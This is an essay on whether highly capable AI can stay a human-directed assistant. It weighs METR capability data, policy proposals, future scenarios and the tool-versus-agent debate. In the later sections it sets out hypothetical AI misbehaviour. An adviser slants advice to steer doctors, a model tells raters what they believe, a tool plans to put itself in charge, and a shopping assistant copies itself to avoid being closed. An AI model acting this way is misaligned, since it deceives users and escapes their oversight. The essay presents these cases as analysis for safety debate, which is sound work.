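# Can AI stay an assistant? The evidence on a middle path between human work and human replacement

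## What a middle path would be, and where AI stands now

The middle path is a lasting state in which artificial intelligence (AI) is highly capable, people still make the decisions that matter, and no AI system has independent goals. It lies between a world where people do skilled work much as they did in 2020, with ordinary software to help, and one where AI systems do that work instead and may gain the power to push people aside. Supporters want most of the benefits that very capable AI could bring, especially in medicine and science, without giving up control. Critics doubt that anyone can create such a state or that it would survive competition.

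### A doctor and a diagnostic system

Suppose a hospital buys a system that reads scans, blood results and clinical notes, and a man comes in with chest pain.

At the most modest setting, the system advises the doctor but takes no action itself. It lists possible diagnoses with a probability for each. The doctor examines the patient, weighs the list against what she finds, and decides what to do.

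At a higher level of automation, the system needs the doctor's approval to act. It settles on a diagnosis, drafts the prescription and books a scan, and she must sign every order before it takes effect. She can refuse any order, but the system determines what she sees and in what form. If she has two hundred orders to sign in a shift, she will not read them all.

At the highest level of automation, the system replaces the doctor. It orders tests, prescribes treatment, follows up with patients, and changes the treatment if it fails. The hospital keeps a few doctors for complaints and unusual cases, or none at all.

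All of these arrangements could use the same underlying model. They differ in the software around it and in what the hospital lets it do.

This clinic illustrates most of the field's terms. **Tool AI** returns information or performs a limited operation on request and leaves the choice of action to a person, as the advising system does. A **human in the loop** is a person who must review or approve what a system does before it takes effect, which is the purpose of the signatures. An **agent** is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, like the system that replaces the doctor. **Assistant-grade AI** is AI that can help with most skilled work and is used under a person's direction. The term describes both what the AI can do and how it is used, so an assistant may be a tool or a closely supervised agent.

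**Augmentation** and **automation** describe how a system is used, not the system itself. In augmentation, a person stays engaged in the task and does it better or faster. In automation, the system does the task in the person's place. A doctor who reads each order the system proposes and changes some of them is using it for augmentation. If she signs the orders without reading them, the hospital has automated diagnosis.

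Whether a system is **goal-directed** is separate from how much it does alone. A goal-directed system chooses its outputs because of the outcomes they bring about, and adapts when it meets obstacles. An adviser that ranks diagnoses by probability is not goal-directed. An adviser whose training rewarded it for lowering readmissions might be, since it could skew the ranking to steer the doctor towards a treatment, then skew it differently if she resisted. So even a system that only advises the doctor can have a goal. It could even acquire an **instrumental goal**, such as staying switched on, which is useful for achieving almost any other goal.

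Agency also comes in degrees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and lists ways to reduce it: narrow what the system knows, restrict what it can do, or shorten the period over which it can plan. The hospital could buy a system that knows only cardiology, can book scans but not prescribe, and plans no further than the end of the appointment. No single restriction would mark the point where it stopped being an agent. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) takes a similar view, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

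Some scholars reject the word "agent" for machines. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, reserves it for beings that act with forethought and intention and can reflect on what they do, and she objects to "collaborator" for the same reason. The definition above describes what machines do rather than what they are, which is her concern, and a system that prescribes overnight with nobody watching needs governing whatever it is called. Following the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she also argues that agency which seems to pass to machines really passes to the people who design and control them. Words like "agent" tend to hide this transfer, which in the clinic is to the vendor.

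### Three claims that can fail separately

A stable middle path requires three things to be true: AI can be a capable assistant without having its own goals, people are still needed, and something prevents competition from ending the arrangement. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

If only the claim about goals fails, the hospital still needs its doctors and the law still requires their signatures, but the system has acquired a goal in training and slants its advice to serve that goal. The doctors still make every decision, but they rely on evidence the system has arranged.

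Or the system has no goals and the law protects the doctor's job, but patients do worse when she overrules the system. She stays employed, but people "make the decisions that matter" only formally.

The last case is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because nothing in it fails technically. The system only advises, and the doctor and the system together do better than either alone. Then a rival clinic drops its doctors and offers care that is nearly as good for a third of the price, and the insurers switch to the cheaper clinic.

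These failures require different kinds of evidence. We can learn about AI systems' goals by testing the systems, and about whether people add anything by running experiments with working people. Neither method can predict what a hospital under price pressure will do, because that depends on markets and law.

### An old idea, with an end date

Licklider proposed this kind of partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. His evidence, which he admitted was a sample of one, was a log of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. In one case he spent hours converting the results of six experiments to a common measure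 and a few seconds seeing what they showed.

Licklider already distinguished augmentation from automation. He wrote that in some large computer systems of the 1950s, automation had replaced most of the operators, and those who stayed mainly did what engineers had failed to automate. He called such systems "semi-automatic" and did not count them as symbiosis.

Licklider did not promise that the partnership would last. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most things in time, and he said that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". Until machines surpassed people, he expected a "fairly long interim" of joint work. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would be capable of serious military problem-solving in 1980, which left about 15 years to use the partnership, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". In *Licklider 1960*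 (2023), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also concludes from the paper that augmentation may be a passing stage on the way to full automation, but one long enough to deserve thought.

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. His example is an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect proposes walls and excavations, and the clerk redraws the building. The clerk also works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person with tools, language and methods, and he expected improvements to continue until every contributing discipline stopped advancing.

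Today's middle path takes Licklider's division of labour and asks for it to last. That is a much stronger demand than he made.

### What agents can do in late 2026

Leading laboratories now sell agents as well as chat assistants. These agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, write software, run experiments and operate other programs for long stretches. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is the first externally released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement on OpenAI's own risk scale.

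The best-known measure of such systems comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that lets the model use tools and act over many steps. Each task gets six independent runs. From the results METR fits a curve in which the chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, rises:

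log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log t

At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the "50% time horizon" is the task length at which log t = a/b. At p = 0.8 the left side is log 4, which gives a shorter horizon. Both horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on tasks where they succeed. A horizon also doesn't guarantee success. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

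On METR's chart, the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. On 20 November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports the headline figures second-hand in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information. They put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at tasks that take a person about one working week, with that length doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

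A "working week" of METR's tasks differs from a week of most jobs. The tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and the people who set the human times came to them without context, like a new hire. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Its suite has also had few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to only 31. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

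### Inside the laboratories

The numbers are smaller in records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which evaluates the company's own agents, estimates that from March to October their unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varies widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

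They imply a 50% horizon of about two hours. If the working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is also a 50% horizon, it is about twenty times longer than the horizon in practice. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the comparison at 80% reliability and finds a wider gap: about 9 minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 at OpenAI, against benchmark-style estimates 41 and 33 times longer. Those estimates are extrapolated from a general capability index, so the exact ratios are not very reliable, but the direction seems right. The gap may partly reflect staff handing over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents got better.

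Four METR researchers also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR very tentatively attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, but two economists cited by Naam, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, think that rising spending and other inputs explain much of it. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

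Anthropic staff told METR that research moves forward mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that the autonomous share would soon grow. This matters for the middle path because, by that account, AI mainly augments researchers even at a company with some of the strongest models and strong reasons to automate. But some researchers now supervise many agents at once. By mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running sixteen or more, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Someone overseeing sixteen agents supervises at some distance, like the doctor with two hundred orders to sign. The agents' work still needs careful reading. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims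 AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

People most clearly outperform AI at tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely cause is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

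OpenAI's researchers, too, mostly credit people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist in pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a model) said that an agent had suggested important ones. Another researcher thought their own judgment about which ideas deserve attention was still better than an agent's, but was not at all sure it would stay better for long.

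## The proposals and scenarios for AI that stays an assistant

Several groups argue that governments, companies and voters can choose now which AI systems to build and how much to hand over to them, rather than wait to see how long human judgement stays ahead of AI. The groups all want people to stay in charge, but they disagree about what to limit. Some would ban a kind of system, others would ban only certain behaviours, and one company asks for no ban and instead proposes to build a different product.

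### Aguirre's three-property test

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He thinks the danger comes from combining the three properties in his definition of AGI: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI would have all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre argues that people are so effective because they combine all three, so a machine that did the same could take over a whole job, not just some of its tasks.

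Systems with only one of the properties worry Aguirre least. His examples, in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, are a bot that bids in auctions, which acts on its own but does only one thing; a small language model, which is broad but weak and passive; and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go but plays only that game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and he would allow them only with major efforts to manage them. He would forbid systems with all three. Even permitted systems can hurt people. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is dangerous, but not in the way a pet tiger is.

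His rule would still allow a lot of powerful AI. Companies could build "oracles" that know a great deal and only answer questions, narrow systems that far outdo people, and general systems of roughly human ability. Engineers could also combine these with ordinary software into larger systems that people can monitor, an idea close to engineer Eric Drexler's "AI services". People would have to stay closely involved and make the key decisions. For whatever the system does alone, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The reason might be a mathematical proof that, for example, a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs. Aguirre hopes AI will help extend the method to complex programs and even to AI itself, though he admits this is very ambitious.

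Here is how four familiar systems come out on the test.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low: returns a prediction on request | Low | Far above human at its one task | One |
| A driverless car | High: drives with nobody at the wheel | Low | About that of a competent driver | One |
| A chat assistant | Low: answers, then waits | High | High in many fields | Two |
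| A coding agent of 2026 | High: works for hours | Unclear | High | Two or three |

AlphaFold and the car are easy to classify. The number of properties a system has indicates how close it comes to being able to replace people in general, but it is a poor guide to everyday harm, since the car can kill someone and AlphaFold can't.

The chat assistant is harder to classify, because the same model becomes an agent once a customer puts it in a scaffold. A regulator would therefore have to assess each use rather than classify the model once, at release.

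Even the coding agent's generality is debatable. Vendors sell it for the seemingly narrow purpose of writing software, but the underlying model can also discuss law or chemistry, and code can be used for almost anything a computer can do, from analysing a drug trial to training another model. Measurements of its autonomy also differ, with a horizon of about a working week on METR's tests and about two hours in OpenAI's own research. If a law set the limit at one working day, the same agent could fall on either side. Today's agents also fail to meet the standard of "at or above the most capable people" when they have to design a useful evaluation. The test therefore still permits the coding agent if read strictly, but a loose reading would forbid a product that thousands of companies already use.

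Aguirre's proposed laws would partly avoid this difficulty by limiting the computing power used to train and run a system, which is easier to measure, and by making developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous combinations.

The test also doesn't ask about goals. A passive adviser with only two of the properties could still slant its advice, as the hospital's diagnostic system might. Aguirre's two definitions of intelligence differ on whether it involves goals. In the test, intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks, which a system could have without having goals. *Keep the Future Human* also defines it more broadly, as the ability to plan and carry out activities that bring the future closer to a set of goals. On that definition, a developer who made a system more intelligent would also make it better at pursuing goals, and could not be sure of keeping its autonomy low.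 The approach depends on the narrower definition being the right one for real systems.

Aguirre expects large job losses over a period of years even if nobody builds AGI, and he suggests some form of universal income. He also leaves room for people to build more independent systems later, if they learn how to do it safely. He answers "maybe" to whether institutions can manage powerful tools, and he is more hopeful only about tools roughly as capable as the most advanced systems of March 2025, when he was writing. That was before GPT-5 and its two-hour horizon. Today's systems are well past the March 2025 level, so his optimism no longer clearly applies to them.

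### A declaration about behaviour

In March 2026 a much larger group published a set of principles that the Future of Life Institute helped coordinate. According to Dawn, the coalition ranged from the conservative strategist Steve Bannon to progressives, labour unions and faith groups. Organisations listed on the declaration's site include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and Pause AI.

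The 33 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) mostly concern what AI systems and their makers do. Under these principles, developers must not design AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Powerful systems must have an off-switch. Nobody may develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Before development begins on a highly autonomous system that people might not be able to control, an independent body with real authority to prohibit it must review it.

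Under these rules a company could build an autonomous, general and highly capable agent if the reviewers agreed and the agent fell short of superintelligence, but Aguirre's test would rule out such an agent. Both proposals come from the same institute, so the difference probably reflects the breadth of the coalition more than a change of mind. Signatories only have to agree with the "spirit" of the principles, which makes it easier for a teachers' union and a conservative think tank to both sign.

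In the preamble, the signatories condemn a "race to replace" people in most jobs, but none of their principles would stop an employer from replacing its staff. The closest requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work. The signatories ask for more on human control. They want people to have both the authority and the capacity to understand and override AI systems. The doctor with two hundred orders to sign has the authority but not the capacity. They also want AI that does the work of a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser to take on the duties of that profession, including disclosure of conflicts of interest. That duty would apply to a vendor whose system favoured one treatment for commercial reasons.

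Some of the prohibitions will be hard to apply. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, but people still supply most of the key ideas. It is unclear whether this counts as a system improving itself autonomously, because the declaration has no threshold for how much of the work people must do. The answer could also change within a year as the agents take on more of the work.

### A company that would sell the middle path

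Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company led by Mira Murati, set out its own version in July 2026 in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The company would let machines work alone on any task they do reliably, but it wants them to recognise when to ask for oversight and people to keep setting the goals. It does not list any systems that should be forbidden.

Thinking Machines expects people to matter because they have knowledge that a central AI would lack. A shopkeeper who rearranges a display knows things about her customers that she has never written down and that will be out of date next month. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners fail because useful knowledge is scattered among people in this way, and the company thinks a single central AI would fail for the same reason. It names chess and mathematics as exceptions. AI can advance quickly in both without people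 because someone can state the goal exactly, the goal doesn't change, and the machine has all the relevant information. In a kitchen or a shop, the company argues, more intelligence would not make up for the missing knowledge.

It therefore makes three proposals. Customers should be able to retrain a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because prompts change that behaviour only superficially. People should be able to interrupt and correct a model while it works, using speech and gesture as well as text. Developers should stop treating METR's time horizon as the main measure of progress, because it measures what AI can do alone, not what people and AI achieve together.

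Thinking Machines would profit if customers agreed. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* describes the company's first product, Tinker, as a platform for training and adapting large models. Thinking Machines openly writes that a laboratory selling one model to everybody gains by absorbing what makes each customer distinct, while a company selling customised models gains when customers stay distinct. This incentive is real, but it concerns organisations, not their workers. A restaurant chain that trains a model on its chefs' habits would own the model and could then employ fewer chefs.

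Thinking Machines would answer that knowledge goes stale, so the chain would need its chefs to keep producing more. Its main example is Toyota, which in 2014 put expert craftsmen back on its production lines to build up skills they could pass on to the machines. The example shows that one firm found it had lost something by automating, but not how many craftsmen a firm needs, and a factory might manage with a handful. The argument also depends on machines being unable to gather local knowledge for themselves. A system that watched every customer in the shop and tried a new display each day might learn much of what the shopkeeper knows.

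### Two scenarios and what they can show

Other groups have described a future in which AI stays an assistant, but they don't ask anyone to commit to it. Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, contains two such scenarios, both set in 2035. In the Tool AI scenario, developers build advanced systems that people can control, often narrow ones, and avoid giving them too much generality or agency. In the d/acc scenario, many groups develop AI, and defensive technology takes priority.

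In the Tool AI scenario, AI systems have some agency, but it is limited, and people keep the judgement. Petrini and Erkers also included national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and robot fleets and pay dividends to citizens. So even with AI kept as a tool, their scenario does not rely on wages alone to spread the gains.

The scenarios are based on interviews and several rounds of comments. Aguirre was one of the 13 contributors to the Tool AI scenario, alongside people from Anthropic, Google and DeepMind, so the scenario is not an independent check on his essay. Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least in the near term. When a reader of the Foresight Institute's launch post remarked that a ban on agents had won little support in informal surveys, a team member replied that people had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution that would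 keep open the option of building AGI later, when society was better prepared. The team member added that the experts might have reacted differently to a proposal to make it permanent.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June by the British Government Office for Science, describes five possible futures. In one, Augmented Growth, AI is much more capable and can automate most of what a remote worker does by 2030, but people remain in the loop for most tasks. The economy booms, some workers lose their jobs, and many new roles appear. Allied countries agree on safety standards but struggle to confirm that everyone is complying. People stay involved for social, legal and practical reasons, including a shortage of computing power, and not because anyone has banned agents.

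Of the other four scenarios, Transformation Economy is the most similar. AI is just as capable and also generally safe, but firms adopt it quickly to save money and cut people out of the process. Large numbers of office workers lose their jobs by 2030, and most of the profits go abroad. Because capability and safety are so similar in the two scenarios, whether people keep their place depends on how firms use the technology and what restrains them.

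It also follows that some people in Augmented Growth may be in the loop because a law requires a signature or customers prefer dealing with a person, rather than because they improve the work. A shortage of computing power is an even weaker reason to expect people to stay in the loop, since companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to end it.

People also stay involved in Slow Burn, another of the five futures, but here it is because AI progress stalls. Skilled workers are still better than AI at strategy, negotiation and open-ended problems, and many of them spend the day managing several agents. This future is probably easier to sustain for a while, because the machines actually need human help. But it lacks the very capable AI that supporters of a middle path want, and the Government Office for Science warns that more jobs could go after 2030 if AI becomes more reliable.

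The office's method shows how far such scenarios can be relied on. For its first set, in 2023, it took five uncertain factors, such as capability and safety, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five that were most varied and informative. For 2026 the office split one factor in two, rewrote all the scenarios and added Augmented Growth, partly to better balance risks and opportunities.

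If a future passes this process, experts could find no contradiction between its parts. The exercise also identifies the conditions a future depends on, which policymakers can watch for or try to bring about. It cannot show how likely a future is, because the office did not consider likelihood. The office also left out any new action by the UK government so that officials could test policies against each scenario. It included Augmented Growth because the set needed a hopeful scenario, so its inclusion is not evidence that it will happen.

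Detail makes a scenario easier to believe, but each added condition makes it less probable. If a scenario requires four independent events, each with a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. Real conditions affect one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The scenarios also stop early, the British one at 2030 and the Foresight one at 2035. The office says that one of its futures could turn into another, so a country could pass through Augmented Growth on its way to Transformation Economy.

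### Whether there is a middle at all

Critics doubt that AI can be transformative and still remain an assistant. They argue that a system that needs a person for the important decisions hasn't yet transformed very much, and that once it no longer needs one, somebody will eliminate the person's job to save money. On this view, AI is an assistant only until it is good enough to work alone.

Aguirre replies that capability has more than one dimension, so a system can surpass people at one task without being able to replace them. AlphaFold does something no biologist can do, but it can't run a laboratory. Hundreds of such systems could transform medicine and still leave plenty of work for doctors and scientists. Thinking Machines would add that even a very general system lacks the knowledge scattered among the people it works with. The two British scenarios support a different reply, that law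 and custom can preserve a place for people even after machines match their abilities.

These replies show that a middle path is possible, but some support it much more strongly than others. The AlphaFold reply is strong for science but weak for general office work, where the leading products are already broad and increasingly autonomous. The knowledge reply depends on machines staying poor at learning on the job. Law and custom can preserve a middle path however capable machines become, but only as long as voters, firms and foreign competitors tolerate the drawbacks. The critics are probably wrong that no middle path exists, but they have a much better case that it would be unstable. Aguirre and the Foresight contributors partly concede this when they describe tools as a stage that people might later choose to leave.

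### What people would give up

Others accept that a world of tools is possible but object that some cures will come later or never if people refuse to build agents. An agent could run experiments through the night or follow thousands of patients at once, and a million agents could work on a disease that has only a few hundred specialists.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre replies that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Many of the most impressive systems, including those for scientific prediction, are narrow ones that he would permit. He argues that physics and medicine already have experts, who need better instruments more than they need rivals. He grants that cures will take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks waiting is the better bet, even if AGI has some enormous benefit that tools can't match, because people can't go back if they rush and lose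 control. If they wait, they can still build AGI once they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will then share in the benefit.

"Almost everyone" leaves out those who die in the meantime, and the argument depends on how many there would be. Suppose agents would cure a disease ten years sooner than tools, and the disease kills 500,000 people a year. Waiting would then mean five million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, it would be worth waiting if that lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Now suppose AGI would prevent half of all deaths, which run at roughly 60 million a year. A ten-year wait would mean 300 million more deaths, and it would have to lower the chance of extinction by almost four points. Someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous will favour waiting in both cases, and so will many people who count future generations.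 Someone who puts the danger at one per cent should wait only in the first case. Much of Aguirre's argument therefore depends on the claim that tools can deliver most of the benefits, which he supports with examples but not with an estimate.

Giving up agents would also mean losing more now than when he wrote. In March 2025 he could say that most AI systems kept people closely involved, and giving up agents mostly meant not building them. Companies now rely on agents to write software and run experiments. His test might let them keep many of these agents, but a stricter ban would take away products that people already use.

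Waiting also works only if other countries wait. A country that held back while a rival built AGI would share the danger and might miss the rewards. Aguirre answers that the winner of a race to AGI would not control what it had built, so neither side has a good reason to race. He may be right, but both governments would have to believe it, and each would want a way to check that the other had stopped.

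## Arguments over whether capable assistance requires goals

Aguirre's test counts intelligence as competence, so it assumes that engineers can make a system more competent without giving it goals. Some researchers think this is impossible for the kinds of help people most want. Their argument has four steps:

- To help with hard problems, a system must search for plans that work.
- A system that searches well for plans chooses its outputs for their outcomes, which makes it goal-directed.
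- Almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on and gain resources.
- A system without goals would be less capable, so people who want the best help will build one that has them.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the case for catastrophe in order to question it. The case depends on the assumption that capable systems have goals. Its other claims are that nobody knows how to give an AI a specific goal, that training tends to produce goals nobody intended, and that enough capable systems with bad goals could take control from people.

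### Karnofsky's two instruction sets

Holden Karnofsky made an early and influential case for tool AI while co-directing GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend the institute, a charity that wanted to make future AI "friendly", to donors. One of his objections was that the institute assumed any very capable AI would be an agent.

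Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Google Maps plans routes much better than he does, but it gains nothing by tricking him.

He described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions:

- Tool: calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. Then show the user A, its likely effects and the alternatives.
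- Agent: calculate which action A would maximise P, given D. Then carry out A.

A program does the same calculation whether it then shows an option to the user or carries it out, so a programmer who can separate the calculation from what follows can make the program only show the option. Karnofsky believed that nearly all software allowed this separation. He also guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence works by listing and scoring options before acting on any. He concluded that a tool should be the "default picture" of AGI.

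Karnofsky had tried out the idea a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute's work. In their emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), they discussed a two-line program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction. Tallinn replied that anyone could turn it into an agent by adding a simple "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries that action out. As an example, he described a master program that queries it for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such an addition would probably work. He also agreed that the tool would be extremely dangerous even without the master program, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

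Tallinn had roughly described the scaffolds that now turn language models into agents. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate planning from acting, but they do so in the software around the model, where a customer can easily undo it. Planning may still be possible without goals, but it seems much less likely that a capable planner would remain a tool once other people could use it.

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* treats the "default picture" as a forecast that events can test. The chat assistants that spread after 2022 fitted that forecast well, since they answered and then waited for the next prompt. But the companies that made them later sold agents too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had warned in 2012 that most software already acts without asking. For example, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a trading program buys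 shares in microseconds.

### What "show the user" involves

Yudkowsky's main objection was that "show the user a plan" is much harder to do than it sounds. Google Maps works on a known network of roads, but a general planner cannot check every possible action, so it must take shortcuts that affect which plan it finds. Even for the Rubik's Cube, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that beat people at such problems would have to do original research, which is very different from looking up a route.

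The tool would also have to explain its result. Suppose it recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures a cancer. A doctor cannot tell from reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted, so she has to trust the tool. Its designers might respond by rewarding explanations that people understand and accept, but then the tool would be choosing its words for their effect on people. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the tool replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost.

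The disagreement is easier to see in symbols. Karnofsky's tool finds the best action,

a* = argmax P(a | D)

and then uses a fixed rule to turn the calculation into a report. A different program could search over reports r:

r* = argmax E[P | the user reads r]

Both programs only put text on a screen, but the one that searches over reports chooses the report that will lead the user to do what maximises P. It is therefore goal-directed and acts through the user, as does a diagnostic adviser that skews its ranking to lower readmissions. Karnofsky's argument holds for programs with a fixed reporting rule, but a program can "show the user" a report without following such a rule.

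Karnofsky answered that programmers have often made complicated software understandable with a good interface. Yudkowsky pointed to the winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and was already hard to interpret. Today's language models are evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Training shaped both their calculations and their wording, so nobody wrote a separate rule for how they report. A hospital can reliably stop a model from sending prescriptions by denying it access to the pharmacy system, but that doesn't make its reports honest. Their honesty depends on what the model's training rewarded.

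In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had come to take AI risk more seriously. He had suspected that experts were unconcerned because they had the tool-agent distinction in mind, and he changed his view partly by getting to know them. This is evidence about experts' reasons, but it does not refute the argument about the two instruction sets. His later essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes, gives a better reason for doubt. Suppose a person rates a model's answers to 100 questions and is wrong about five of them. A model that always tells the truth gets 95 good ratings, while a model that works out what the rater believes and says it gets 100. Training that favours high ratings will tend to produce the second model, even if everyone involved wanted the truth.

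### A plan to stop being a tool

Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, saw a problem even with a tool that reports honestly. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking one for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources its owner has. Suppose a charity asks how to distribute mosquito nets with its staff and budget. The charity's most capable resource may be the tool itself, so the best plan could be to let the tool run the whole programme. The plan might do this without stating it openly, by having staff consult the tool at every step and always follow its advice.

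A tool that ranks "put me in charge" first has rated that plan as the most effective, but it need not want the plan carried out. Armstrong adds that a tool might hide this part of its plan, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it. But a tool that hid part of its plan to get a result would already have a goal, so this possibility cannot show how a tool without goals would acquire them.

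One reader objected that Google Maps does not send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool told to do a limited task and stop will stop. The reply was that a tool can stop after printing a plan that would create an agent if carried out. Both points are fair. The charity is safe if its managers read the plan, understand what it would set up and feel free to refuse. Armstrong's argument therefore applies mostly to plans too long or too technical for anyone to check.

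So far, companies have connected chat models to their files and software without the models persuading them to, because they could see that it would save time.

### How an ordinary aim becomes dangerous

A goal can be dangerous without being hostile to people. Cold Takes gives the example of an assistant with a web browser, limited access to its user's bank account and the instruction to buy a great television for a great price. The essay says the assistant has an "aim" in the sense that a chess computer aims for checkmate. The computer calculates and chooses moves that lead to a particular result, and it needn't desire anything to do so.

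Suppose the shop has a sale on Friday. If the assistant is still running then, it has a 90 per cent chance of getting a good deal. There is a 20 per cent chance that its user will close it before Friday, in which case it buys nothing. Its chance of success is therefore 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. If it copies itself to another computer where the user can't close it, the chance rises to 90 per cent. An assistant that ranks plans only by the chance of a good purchase will prefer to copy itself. It has acquired the instrumental goal of staying switched on, although its user asked only for a television. More money or computing power could also raise its chance of success, so it could acquire the goal of getting those too.

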